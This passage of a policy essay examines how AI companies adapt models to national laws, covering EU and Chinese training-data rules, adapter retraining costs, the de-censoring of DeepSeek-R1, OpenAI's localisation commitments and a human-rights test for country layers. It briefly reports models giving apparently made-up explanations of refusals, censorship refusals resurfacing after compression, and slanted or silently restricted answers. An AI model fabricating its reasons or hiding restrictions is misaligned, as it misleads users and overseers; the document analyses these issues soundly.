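Article 53 also requires a public summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning, but exempts text that a system retrieves while answering, unless the model learns from it. The examples used to train a Norwegian adapter would therefore count as training data, but a Norwegian rule that the system only retrieves from a document store would not.

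A firm that modifies another firm's model so much that it becomes the provider of the result describes only the data it added and names the original model. This fits the division of labour in software, where a translator is responsible only for the German file.

A local layer cannot satisfy the duty to publish a summary, but this is only a minor problem for the layered design. The company can comply without changing the model's weights, and one common model needs fewer summaries than 50 national models.

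The summary could also help people look for local norms in the core. The European Commission hopes the summary will let firms that build on a model assess how diverse its data is. But the template requires only a list of the websites that supplied the most text, normally the top 10%, and not the exact mix of sources. The list would miss most of the state media text that Waight and colleagues traced, because the copies were scattered across other sites.

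### China's rules on answers and sources

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. They regulate both the answers a model gives, which must not contain prohibited content, and how it is trained. Developers must use data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and work to make the data more accurate, objective and diverse. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it and correct the problem, for example by training the model further, so a complaint about one answer can lead to a change in the weights.

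The national standard GB/T 45654-2025 is formally a recommendation, but developers can use it to prepare for the security assessment that many public services need. It grew out of a 2024 technical document that gave numerical limits. For example, before collecting text from a source, a developer should check a sample and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful.

The same 2024 document called for at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second set included questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a filter that blocked every mention of politics would fail. A company might still pass by combining a filter with well-written local instructions.

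Neither a filter nor instructions can meet the rule on sources. Some political criticism that is illegal in China is lawful elsewhere, so a company that applied the 5% limit to a base model for the whole world might have to leave out a website that historians in London rely on.

### Personal data in the weights

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies when a company trains a model on information about identifiable people, and it may also apply to the trained model. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract people's data from it or obtain that data through ordinary questions.

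This test partly concerns outputs, so a filter that stops a chatbot from repeating someone's address may help. But anyone who obtains the weights can run them without the filter. The Board also says that if a developer broke the law during training but later makes the model truly anonymous, the regulation no longer applies to the model's operation, though regulators can still act over the training.

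In a serious case, regulators may order a company to erase a dataset or the model itself. Such an order would cause much more disruption if every country's version shared the same weights. A company with a separate European model could erase that model and still serve Brazil.

### Duties on the company

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, regulate developers of the most powerful models. Both require large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers normally have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York.

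A Californian policy layer would not help satisfy these laws, because they require people at the company to write the framework and to notice and report incidents. The laws also don't conflict with a common model, since they don't require it to behave differently in California than elsewhere.

Layers could add some reporting work, because SB 53 requires a report when a developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. An adapter that taught a model Norwegian etiquette would be very unlikely to count as a substantial modification, but one that weakened the model's refusals might.

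### When a law reaches the training data

If a local layer cannot satisfy a country's law on training, the developer can follow the strictest rule everywhere, train a separate model for that country, or stay out of its market.

Copyright is the clearest example of the first response. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to respect opt-outs when they collect web pages. Quintais described an early draft of the code as voluntary extraterritoriality, because companies would promise to follow European rules even when training elsewhere. OpenAI and Google signed the final version in 2025. If they keep that promise while training one common model, a French publisher's opt-out also affects the model that people in Texas use.

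One such rule may do little harm, but the losses add up. If ten countries each excluded 5% of a training collection, they would together remove half of it if none of the exclusions overlapped, or about 40% if the exclusions were independent (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.4). Real exclusions would partly overlap and would fall heavily on certain subjects, such as politics.

One model can always satisfy every country's training bans by leaving out all the banned text, though the model may be poor as a result. The laws would be impossible to reconcile only if one country required training on text that another banned, and there seems to be no well-documented case of this. Conflicting demands about answers, such as where to draw Kashmir's border, can be met by adding a different local layer for each country to the same weights.

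Apple uses a separate model, Qwen, in China, though it has not said that Chinese training rules were the reason. A modular model might be a cheaper compromise. Removing a module could take some personal data out of the weights, but it could not undo the copying that occurred during the module's training.

Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, although Europeans could still use products that others had built with those models. Meta said it excluded them because European regulation was unpredictable.

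A company may also leave a country and come back. In March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, partly because it saw no legal basis for collecting so much personal data for training. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after adding clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of one's data in training, and an age check. The changes it announced did not include retraining the model.

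## What separation costs, and what late correction costs

In software, the main argument for separating country-specific parts early is that separating them late is a big job, as Lotus and State Street found. OpenAI's return to Italy was cheap partly because the company didn't change the model's weights. For AI, the argument matters most when a company has to change what a model has learned. The company would then have to compare the cost of building and maintaining local layers with the cost of training a common model first and correcting its norms later.

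### Moving an adapter to a new base model

A German resource file usually still works with a new version of the program, because the program looks up the same entries. But an adapter works only with the weights it was trained on, and companies often replace those weights. Apple changed the model on its phones at least three times between mid-2025 and June 2026.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to adapters when the base model changes. It studied personal taste, not national norms. Nineteen people had each tagged between 92 and 251 films, and each person had a separate adapter that learned to predict which of 15 tags they would choose.

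The smallest change was a refresh of Qwen3-4B that altered its weights but kept its structure. The old adapters still loaded, but their average accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.6%, and the model got 23% of its previously correct answers wrong. The old adapters no longer fitted after larger upgrades, such as Qwen3.5, which has fewer layers than Qwen3 and a different vocabulary.

The researchers also tried a published method for converting an adapter's weights to suit a new model. After an upgrade from Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini, the converted adapters scored 8.9%, while the new model scored 26.3% with no adapter. The researchers had to implement the method from its equations themselves, which may have contributed to the failure. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) proposes a different conversion and reports that it works well between Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

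Training a new adapter was much more successful.

| Setup | Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3-4B to Qwen3.5-4B | Phi-3.5-mini to Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model with the personal adapter | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model with a general film-tagging adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| The same, with eight of the person's own examples in the prompt | 39.4% | 49.8% | 50.9% |
| New adapter trained on the person's tags | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |
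| New adapter trained to imitate the old model | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |

A company can keep the examples it used for its Norwegian adapter, so retraining should be straightforward. But even when average accuracy recovered, 13% to 21% of the answers that were right before the upgrade were wrong afterwards. Some of this is chance, since two identical training runs on the Qwen models differed by two or three points in accuracy. Such changes could still matter for a legal norm. For example, a Thai adapter might keep the same overall score while changing its answer about the king.

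The row for examples in the prompt gives little evidence about whether written rules survive an upgrade, because Chen and colleagues did not try the same prompt on the old model. Text needs no conversion for a new model, but its effect needs testing again, because Gemma and Qwen sometimes applied the same Bluesky policy differently.

Retraining adapters takes little computing. *ReLoRA* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives about four hours on an Nvidia A100 graphics processor as an example for one adapter and a moderately sized dataset. At that rate, 50 countries would need 200 hours for each new base model, or 800 hours a year with four releases. A large model would need more, but even a hundred times as much would be only 80,000 hours a year.

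A company might save some of this by reusing old adapters. Xu and colleagues simulated an update by training Llama 3.1 8B on more text. When they added the old adapters without adjustment, the updated model scored 35.6% at sorting newsgroup posts by topic and 52.4% on a general knowledge test. Adjusting how strongly the adapter and the update each counted raised the scores to 77.2% and 73.4%. The best settings differed between the two tasks, so a company would probably have to find new ones for each country.

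### A hundred thousand checks a year

Testing probably costs more than computing. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a company serves 50 jurisdictions, releases four models a year and has 500 test questions for each jurisdiction:

50 × 4 × 500 = 100,000 checks a year

At one minute per answer, a person would need about 1,670 hours to judge them all, roughly one full-time job. A model may answer differently on another attempt, so a company that repeated each question five times, as the Oversight Board did, would need five such jobs. A large company could afford that, though it would need people who knew the language and law of every jurisdiction. AI judges could do much of the work, but someone would have to check them too.

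Testing layers in combination takes far more checks than testing each one alone. An agent that books a hotel in Thailand for someone in Germany may need both countries' rules, and 50 countries form 1,225 pairs. Asking 500 questions about every pair after each of four yearly releases would take 2.45 million checks a year. A company would probably test only the pairs that its users often need.

Most of the original 100,000 checks would be needed even without separation, however, because a company that taught one model the norms of all 50 countries would have to ask the same questions after each release. The two designs differ more when a rule changes between releases. If Norway changed its law on beer advertising, a company with a separate Norwegian prompt or guard could repeat just the 500 Norwegian questions, while a company with a joint model would have to repeat all 25,000.

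An adapter that only Norwegian users load would also leave the other 49 countries unaffected. But the company would need extra test questions about safety and general ability, because fine-tuning can have side effects.

### Testing with an invented country

Pseudo-localisation is an easy way for software developers to find text that they forgot to separate from the code. A tool replaces every entry in the resource file with a distorted but readable version, so that "Save file" becomes "[!!! Šåvé fîlé !!!]". A programmer who reads only English can then spot mistakes while using the program. A phrase that still appears in ordinary letters is probably written into the code, and a missing bracket shows that the screen has cut off some text. Microsoft has used this method since the late 1990s. The test can run automatically on every new build, long before developers hire a translator.

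An AI company could try something similar with a policy layer for an invented country. The layer might ban umbrella advertisements but allow any beer advertisement and any criticism of the king. A model that refused to advertise umbrellas would be following the layer, but if it also hesitated to advertise beer, it would be following a norm from somewhere else, most likely its weights.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* did part of this by setting its requests in an invented place. It found that models more often refused requests to mobilise people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. A tester who looked only for refusals to criticise a government would have missed this. But the study did not give models an invented country's rules, and it could not separate the effects of the weights from those of a provider's filters.

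Testing only with an invented country can also miss norms tied to a real one. The Chinese models in this study were stricter about China, and a model like them could pass the invented-country test but refuse the same request about Beijing. To catch this, testers would have to compare the invented country with real ones, which brings back much of the work that pseudo-localisation avoids.

### Correcting DeepSeek-R1

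The best-documented attempts to reduce a country's norms in a finished model involve DeepSeek-R1. In 2025, the American AI search company Perplexity released a corrected version called R1 1776. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored* reports that the company trained it further on answers to 40,000 prompts on about 300 topics that China censors. Perplexity then tested both versions on 1,000 sensitive prompts. The original censored about 85% of them, while human and AI judges rated every answer from R1 1776 as uncensored.

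The correction seemed to do little harm elsewhere. Scores on three standard tests changed by a few tenths of a percent, and the score on a difficult mathematics test fell from 80.96% to 79.8%. *R1 1776*, the description Perplexity published with the model, states that the correction had no impact on core reasoning. Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1*, however, reports that R1 1776 had become significantly worse at a mathematics test in Chinese. Microsoft had an interest in finding faults because it was presenting its own corrected version of R1, but Perplexity's published tests could easily have missed this decline.

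*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) reports a more serious problem, found in an independent test of a smaller R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision, the model refused none of the politically sensitive topics at issue. But a copy compressed to 8 bits per weight to save memory refused ten groups of them and would not explain what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989.

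Perplexity had evaluated the full-precision model, but its live service ran the compressed one. The company had fixed this by 8 April 2025. The refusals were evidently not completely gone from the weights, since compression, an ordinary step to save memory, brought them back.

Microsoft used more data than Perplexity, with about 350,000 examples on topics where people had reported biases and another 110,000 on safety and when to refuse. On 3,300 previously blocked prompts in 11 languages, its model answered 99.3%, the same share as R1 1776. The model's general reasoning remained about as good as DeepSeek-R1's. Microsoft warns that it may still have some of DeepSeek-R1's biases, particularly cultural and demographic ones.

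Like other counts of refusals, these tests can miss answers that repeat the official view. China Media Project's *DeepSeeking Truth* (2025) describes a different "uncensored" version of R1, which predates R1 1776. When asked in Chinese about sensitive statistics, the model searched only for official data. It could find no accurate statistics on how many people in Taiwan identify as Taiwanese, although institutions there regularly poll on this. Removing a model's refusals is a separate task from removing its slant, which is harder to measure.

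Late correction therefore took fairly little data but was incomplete. Neither company's model description gives the cost in money or labour, but 40,000 examples is very little text compared with a pretraining dataset. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that other groups have reduced R1's political refusals by editing or compressing its weights, and that they too largely preserved its test scores. According to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*, Perplexity named finding accurate, well-reasoned answers for the new examples as one of its biggest challenges, and it did not disclose all its sources.

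Perplexity could not search R1's weights the way State Street's engineers had searched their code, so it started from a list of topics chosen by experts and looked for prompts about them. A norm on an unlisted topic could easily have remained in the model.

### Correcting the next release

Once State Street had moved a phrase into a resource file, it stayed there, but a company that corrects somebody else's model may have to start again with the next version. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports a test of successive DeepSeek models with 50 questions on subjects sensitive in China. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek-V3 gave complete answers to 52% of the questions in December 2024, the first R1 to 30% in January 2025, and the version released that May to 2%. In English, the May version was slightly more open than the first R1.

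Corrected models also go out of use. According to *MAI DS R1*, a page on the AI services marketplace OpenRouter, no provider there has offered Microsoft's version since 12 December 2025. Applying the same correction to a newer DeepSeek model would require repeating the training and the tests.

A company that trains its own base model is in a better position because it can keep its correction examples and include them in the post-training of each release, much as it would keep the examples for an adapter. Both designs therefore require new training and testing for each release, though the examples can be reused.

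### The price of a national model

A government or company could also train its own model instead of using a common one. Switzerland's Apertus, a fully open multilingual model, gives an idea of the cost. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that training the largest version took about three months and more than six million graphics-processor hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that would be more than $12 million.

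The total effort was larger. EPFL's *Apertus*, a page from one of the universities behind the model, puts the computing for Apertus and related research at more than ten million hours. Engineers also had to adapt a supercomputer built for many kinds of science. When the project checked large numbers of websites to see whether publishers had opted out, the traffic resembled a cyberattack and set off alarms at internet providers.

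A national model also has to be run and updated. Public AI, which offers Apertus internationally, set aside more than 115,000 processor hours for a single month, according to its *With love, from Switzerland*. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* announces that the Swiss developers have since released a successor. This work supports research as well as Swiss norms, because researchers can inspect the model's training data and code.

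Latam-GPT, a Chilean-led model for Latin America, looks far cheaper at $550,000 because that is the price of adapting a common model. Tech Policy Press' *LatamGPT Navigates the Gap Between Regional Aspiration and Market Realities* gives its initial funding as about $300,000 from Chile's national AI centre and $250,000 from a regional development bank. AlgeriaTech's *A Continent Builds Its Own AI* reports that its developers built it on Meta's Llama 3.1, adding more than 300 billion words and word fragments of Latin American text. Latam-GPT may therefore have inherited some of Llama's norms along with its abilities.

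The budget may also leave out some of the work, because more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists took part. IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* reports that later versions will run on a new $4.5 million supercomputer. Dawn's *Chile launches Latam-GPT* reports that, with its tiny budget, the model has "no chance" of competing with the largest models.

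Local layers take far less computing than separate national models. Fifty national models on the scale of Apertus would take 300 million processor hours, while one such model with 50 adapters would take little more than six million. The two sets of figures come from different processors, but that could not account for so large a gap. A country may still want its own model for other reasons, such as control over the training data or a guarantee that a foreign company cannot withdraw the model.

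### Measured costs and borrowed ones

Published computing figures support the advantage of layers over 50 separate national models, but not their advantage over late correction. Chen and colleagues measured the loss when adapters move between small models, though only for tasks such as tagging films. Perplexity and Microsoft measured how much further training reduced one model's refusals. Nobody has compared building norms into a layer from the start with correcting the same norms later in an otherwise identical model, so the claim that early separation costs less still rests on an analogy with software.

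The R1 cases count somewhat against early separation, because companies released corrected versions within months of the original, whereas Lotus needed two years to separate text from code. Finding out what remains of the old norm seems to take the most work in late correction, and early separation reduces that work only if the base model did not learn the same norm from other text. Written rules have the best case on cost, because a company can change one country's rule and test it there without retraining anything.

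## Who decides what may vary between countries

A written rule is easy to change for one country, whatever the rule is about. One sentence in a Norwegian system prompt can stop a chatbot from recommending beer brands, and another could stop it from mentioning a strike. Both are equally easy for an engineer to add, test and remove, so the fact that a norm is easy to keep apart from the base model is no evidence that it should vary between countries.

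Resource files in software seldom raised the question of who decides what may vary, because a Swiss customer loses nothing by seeing a German date. But under a rule against criticising a king, people who want to criticise him or hear the criticism do lose something. By contrast, few people would object if norms about when to praise a host's cooking varied between countries, but these are very hard to separate from the rest of a model.

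### OpenAI's policy

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) describes one global model that the company adapts to local languages, laws and culture, which is essentially the layered design. OpenAI offers this because only a few countries can build the most capable models themselves, and governments have told the company that they want more than a translated product.

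OpenAI applies some rules, which it calls red lines, to every version of its models, including those made with governments. It forbids using the models for severe harms, including terrorism, mass surveillance, persecution, violence and weapons of mass destruction. It also forbids using them for targeted or large-scale exclusion or manipulation, for undermining human autonomy, or for eroding participation in civic processes. It commits to protecting users' privacy.

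OpenAI makes further promises for products it offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT. People should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety. Localisation may change the language or tone, but it "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, OpenAI will tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. OpenAI will also point out anything it has added.

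The promise about facts is hard to reconcile with omissions required by law. Suppose someone in Bangkok asks for a summary of protest speeches and ChatGPT leaves out the criticism of the king. A notice that something is missing would be much better than silence, but the summary would still be unbalanced.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, is more explicit about this. In the October version, OpenAI (2025) wrote that localisation should never override the Spec's more binding rules "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February statement leaves out that exception, although OpenAI still expects in it that some content will be omitted for legal reasons. The two texts are compatible if OpenAI means that it will not choose to slant an answer but will withhold part of one when a law requires it.

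OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a narrower commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in products like ChatGPT. That wording applies to written instructions but not to fine-tuning or filters, which only the broader promises cover.

A larger gap is that the Model Spec encourages, but does not require, outside developers and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT accounts to follow the consumer principles. OpenAI explains that the principles may not make sense in all cases, and that users can always turn to its consumer products for a transparent experience. A civil servant whose ministry supplies the chatbot could therefore receive a restricted answer with no notice of the restriction. They would find out only if they suspected the omission and asked the ordinary ChatGPT the same question.

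OpenAI also acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. There seems to be no public report of a user receiving a notice about a legal omission, though such notices may have gone unreported.

### A school version for Estonia

OpenAI's first example of localisation is a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that includes local curricula and teaching methods. According to Apolitical, a network for public servants, Estonia had to change its law in December 2025 before schools could use AI applications in formal teaching. Students began getting access in late January 2026. The AI Leap programme covers all 154 upper secondary schools and about 20,000 students.

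OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room*, a newsletter about an Estonian hackathon, describes the school version's prompts as customised to Estonian teaching and culture, so the local layer seems to be at least partly written instructions. Adapting lessons to Estonia is about as harmless as adapting a date format, and nothing published about the local layer suggests that it restricts political speech.

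Estonia has also examined the programme in public. The AI Leap foundation commissioned an independent review from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. According to AI Leap, the review considered technology partners and public responsibility as well as the learning app. *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, reports that the review covers 12 risks, including one to the Estonian language and culture. The review's main conclusion is that AI can strengthen Estonian education only if educational goals direct the use of the technology.

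Whether the programme helps students learn is still unknown, and researchers are running a 12-month randomised trial. 182 respondents gave the programme's learning app an average of 3.07 out of 5, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of an OpenAI report on education. In that report, OpenAI advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that suppliers cannot veto, advice that would suit a layer of political norms even better.

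### A government version for the Emirates

On the day OpenAI published its policy, Albergotti (2026) reported on a much harder case in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*. OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi AI group, on a version for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) government. This version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. Someone who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

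OpenAI would make the UAE version by further training an existing model, because building a new one would cost too much. It would also keep offering the global ChatGPT there, adapted to Emirati law and with notices about restrictions. Albergotti gives the example of a country that bans the promotion of LGBTQ content, where ChatGPT might respond to a question about gay rights with a notice that the request violates local law.

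Offering consumers a chatbot that promoted the monarchy's line would probably break OpenAI's promise about the balance of facts. But this version is for government use, so that promise may not apply. The red line against eroding participation in civic processes would still apply, but it is vague enough that OpenAI and a critic could interpret it very differently.

OpenAI also has a financial interest in the outcome. G42's chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. An investment fund backed by G42 bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and OpenAI's chief executive was seeking another $50 billion from investors when the story appeared. This is a reason not to let OpenAI alone interpret its rules, though it doesn't show that OpenAI would relax them for the UAE.

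No launch of the Emirati government version seems to have been reported since. The UAE has meanwhile joined OpenAI's education programme, along with countries such as Kazakhstan, Jordan and Greece. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that more than a million Jordanian students had used an AI assistant called Siraj and that 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed AI training. The announcement does not describe how political or religious subjects are handled in each country.

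### Other companies' rules

The Oversight Board notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all tell users not to break local laws. This makes users responsible for obeying the law but doesn't settle what a model should do when the law forbids criticism of a government. Google's AI principles and Anthropic's original constitution for Claude, a statement of the values the model should follow, refer explicitly to human rights, while xAI places more emphasis on user control. The Board considers it unclear how any of these companies handles conflicts between national law and human rights.

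Company practice is sometimes clearer. X limited some of Grok's image generation only in places where those images are illegal, and Apple's plans for China include a filter from a local supplier. Local law determines the restriction in both cases, but neither company has published a general rule for which laws it would refuse to apply.

### Layers and self-government

The case for layers begins with disagreement among free countries. Norway's elected parliament banned alcohol advertising, and an American company has no obvious right to overrule it just because Americans would have chosen differently. In the dispute over Google's search results, the EU's highest court also accepted that countries balance privacy and access to information differently. A shared model with no local settings would impose one country's compromise on all the others, usually without anyone having voted for it.

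This argument is weaker where people cannot change their laws. An Emirati rule about the monarchy may express the ruler's wishes rather than the public's, so a company that enforces it does little to respect self-government.

But layers have a second advantage that doesn't depend on democracy. A bad law does less damage if it affects only the country that made it. In the Board's tests, some models seemed to apply restrictive countries' speech norms to a user in Australia. The Board says that when social media companies comply with laws that violate human rights, blocking content only in the country concerned is less restrictive because people elsewhere can still see it. A Thai policy layer could similarly limit a chatbot's restrictions to Thailand, if the Thai norm was not also in the base model.

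### One behaviour everywhere

Defenders of a single global behaviour worry mainly about people whose own government is the problem. A journalist in Riyadh needs help with an article about the crown prince more than one in Oslo does, but a model with a faithful Saudi layer would refuse to give it. Keeping the restriction in that layer would protect only people outside Saudi Arabia.

A ready-made layer may also make censorship easier to demand. If a company has only one model, a government that wants a different answer must persuade it to build something new, and the company can truthfully reply that this would be expensive and slow. Once every country has its own settings, the government needs only to ask for another line of text. The Yahoo case shows how an existing capability can strengthen such a demand, since the Paris court relied on the company's targeted advertisements when it ordered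 Yahoo to block French users from the auctions.

The effect probably varies. Governments demanded filtering from search engines and social networks long before AI companies had policy layers, and a state with a large market can insist that a company build a new system. A government may also block a chatbot that makes no concessions, leaving its citizens with a domestic one that conceals more. But Albergotti points out that people may turn to open models that run on their own devices, which governments would find harder to control.

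Someone also has to decide what a single global behaviour should be. OpenAI says any employee can propose changes to its Model Spec and a broad group of staff approves the final text. The company also collects public feedback, but Norwegians and Thais have no vote. Its home government may also have views on what counts as neutral. In July 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers to factual questions. Calvert notes that all but one of the Commission's examples were hypothetical. If the policy took effect, an American regulator would help decide what counts as distortion in a model used around the world.

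A company that wants the same behaviour everywhere might also choose the strictest country's rule, as media organisations feared in the Yahoo case. A common standard protects the journalist in Riyadh only if it is permissive and the company defends it when a government threatens to shut the company out.

### A model of one's own

Supporters of national models think both designs let the wrong party make the main decision. A government may write the Norwegian layer, but an American company owns the base model, decides which settings exist and can remove them. In 2025, Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* asked how much customisation OpenAI would permit and who defines the "democratic AI" it says it wants to spread. OpenAI had by then described the democratically aligned world as every country except China and its few allies, so the Emirates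 would apparently count as democratically aligned.

The American government is also involved. OpenAI offered other countries customised versions of ChatGPT "in coordination with the US government". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that in 2026 the company postponed the launch of GPT-5.6 for weeks after US officials raised cybersecurity concerns. The delay may have been wise, but any country that relied on the model also had to wait, whatever its own assessment of the risk.

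Running a model on local computers gives a country only partial control over it. According to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*, business customers can now have OpenAI's models run on hardware inside the Emirates. The country gains control over where its data goes, but OpenAI still owns the weights.

A national model lets people decide what goes into the training text as well as what the model produces. When Chile's then president, Gabriel Boric, presented Latam-GPT, he said the region could develop its own critical perspective on AI (Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT*). The model may also have practical benefits. A Chilean entrepreneur told AFP that it can recognise regional slang and idioms, which he wants for customer service (Dawn).

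The usual objection is cost, and countries without a competitive model may have little choice. Estonia's education ministry negotiated with the French company Mistral, but Mistral's product was not ready. The ministry told The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that it would still negotiate with any European supplier whose model meets its criteria. In the meantime, it gained some control through a contract that barred OpenAI and Google from training their models on student data and required them to store the programme's data in agreed locations. A small country can therefore bargain over a foreign product, at least while it is willing to switch suppliers.

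National control also doesn't guarantee control by the nation's people. A government that owns the model can censor it without asking a foreign company, and people outside the government may be unable to insist on a notice. The journalist in Riyadh would be no safer with a Saudi model. Switzerland's open model avoids much of this problem because outsiders can inspect it, as they could an open model from any other country.

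Countries can use more than one of these approaches. Chile led the work on Latam-GPT, and in November 2026 it also signed an agreement with OpenAI to support AI in public administration, train civil servants and help startups. OpenAI says a US Department of Commerce export programme supports the partnership.

### What the Oversight Board recommends

The Oversight Board wants companies to publish policies on how they respond when a government demands restrictions that conflict with human rights, though it does not ask them to ignore every national law. It also wants them to disclose government requests that affect a model's answers at any stage, including training, fine-tuning, testing before release and later changes. This would cover a request to slant the training examples as well as one to add a filter.

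The Board wants users to receive a specific notice, naming the jurisdiction and the restriction, when a legal restriction, company policy, formal request or informal pressure leads to a refusal or affects an answer. This goes further than OpenAI's promise, which covers content omitted because of legal requirements and information the company adds. A minister's request by phone is not a legal requirement, so OpenAI could comply without having to show the notice it promises for legal omissions.

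Such notices are feasible when a company applies a known rule. In 2024, following an earlier recommendation by the Board, Meta began telling users when it had removed a post because of a government request. A guard model could likewise report which rule it had applied. A norm learned from state media is much harder to disclose, because the company may not know that it affected an answer and the model may be unable to identify its effect. The model's explanation might also be made up, as some seemed to be in the Board's tests.

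The Board therefore also recommends human-rights due diligence, in which companies look for such effects and correct them at every stage from choosing training data to release. Companies should also share what they learn with businesses and governments that build on their models. Suzor adds that independent experts should assess the models continuously. The recommendations do not bind AI companies. They would make hidden restrictions easier to find, but a company could still be wrong to apply a restriction it had fully disclosed.

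### A human-rights test for layers

International law offers a possible rule for what a layer may withhold. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes three tests:

- Legality: a public law sets out the restriction clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
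- Legitimate aim: the restriction protects other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or public morals.
- Necessity: the restriction is needed for that aim, and no milder measure would achieve it. It must also be proportionate to the benefit.

A company could apply the same tests before adding a restriction to a country's layer.

| Restriction in a layer | Legality | Legitimate aim | Necessity |
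|---|---|---|---|
| In Norway, no promotion of beer brands | Passes if the advertising ban covers chatbots | Public health | Probably passes, since users can still get information about beer |
| In Norway, no discussion of the history of brewing | Fails, because the ban concerns advertising | Public health | Fails |
| In Thailand, no criticism of the king | The law is public, but critics consider it too vague | The state cites national security | Fails under the UN committee's interpretation |
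| Anywhere, no mention of a corruption case after a minister's phone call | Fails | Probably none | Fails |

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, treats political criticism as highly protected. The Board relies on the Committee's interpretation when it concludes that laws punishing criticism of the authorities are incompatible with the covenant. The rule would therefore allow many local differences without letting a government protect itself from criticism, which is the main advantage of using it for layers.

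One objection is that companies are the wrong judges. A court hears both sides and publishes its reasons, while a company's lawyers may decide in private that a Thai law fails the test and so overrule Thailand's own courts. An independent body like the Oversight Board could help, but the Board has authority only over Meta's platforms, and Meta funds it through a trust.

The covenant also does not bind every state. China signed but never ratified it, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have not joined. The Board replies that companies are themselves responsible for respecting human rights under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. But these principles are not a treaty, and where laws conflict with human rights, companies are only expected to "seek ways to honor" those rights. If refusing a demand means leaving the country, a company still has to decide whether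 a restricted chatbot is better for people there than none.

Experts applying the test may disagree. In 1996, the Human Rights Committee accepted France's conviction of a man for denying the Holocaust, partly because the restriction served to protect Jewish people from antisemitism. In 2011, the committee stated in its general guidance that laws punishing opinions about historical facts are incompatible with the covenant. A company designing a French layer could cite the committee's work either for including such a restriction or for leaving it out.

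The test also covers only restrictions. It is of little use in deciding whether a chatbot should recommend bringing a gift to dinner, and it doesn't clearly forbid a layer that adds praise for a monarchy without withholding anything. OpenAI's rule on the balance of facts covers added praise more directly, but it may not apply to a version made for the monarchy's own government.
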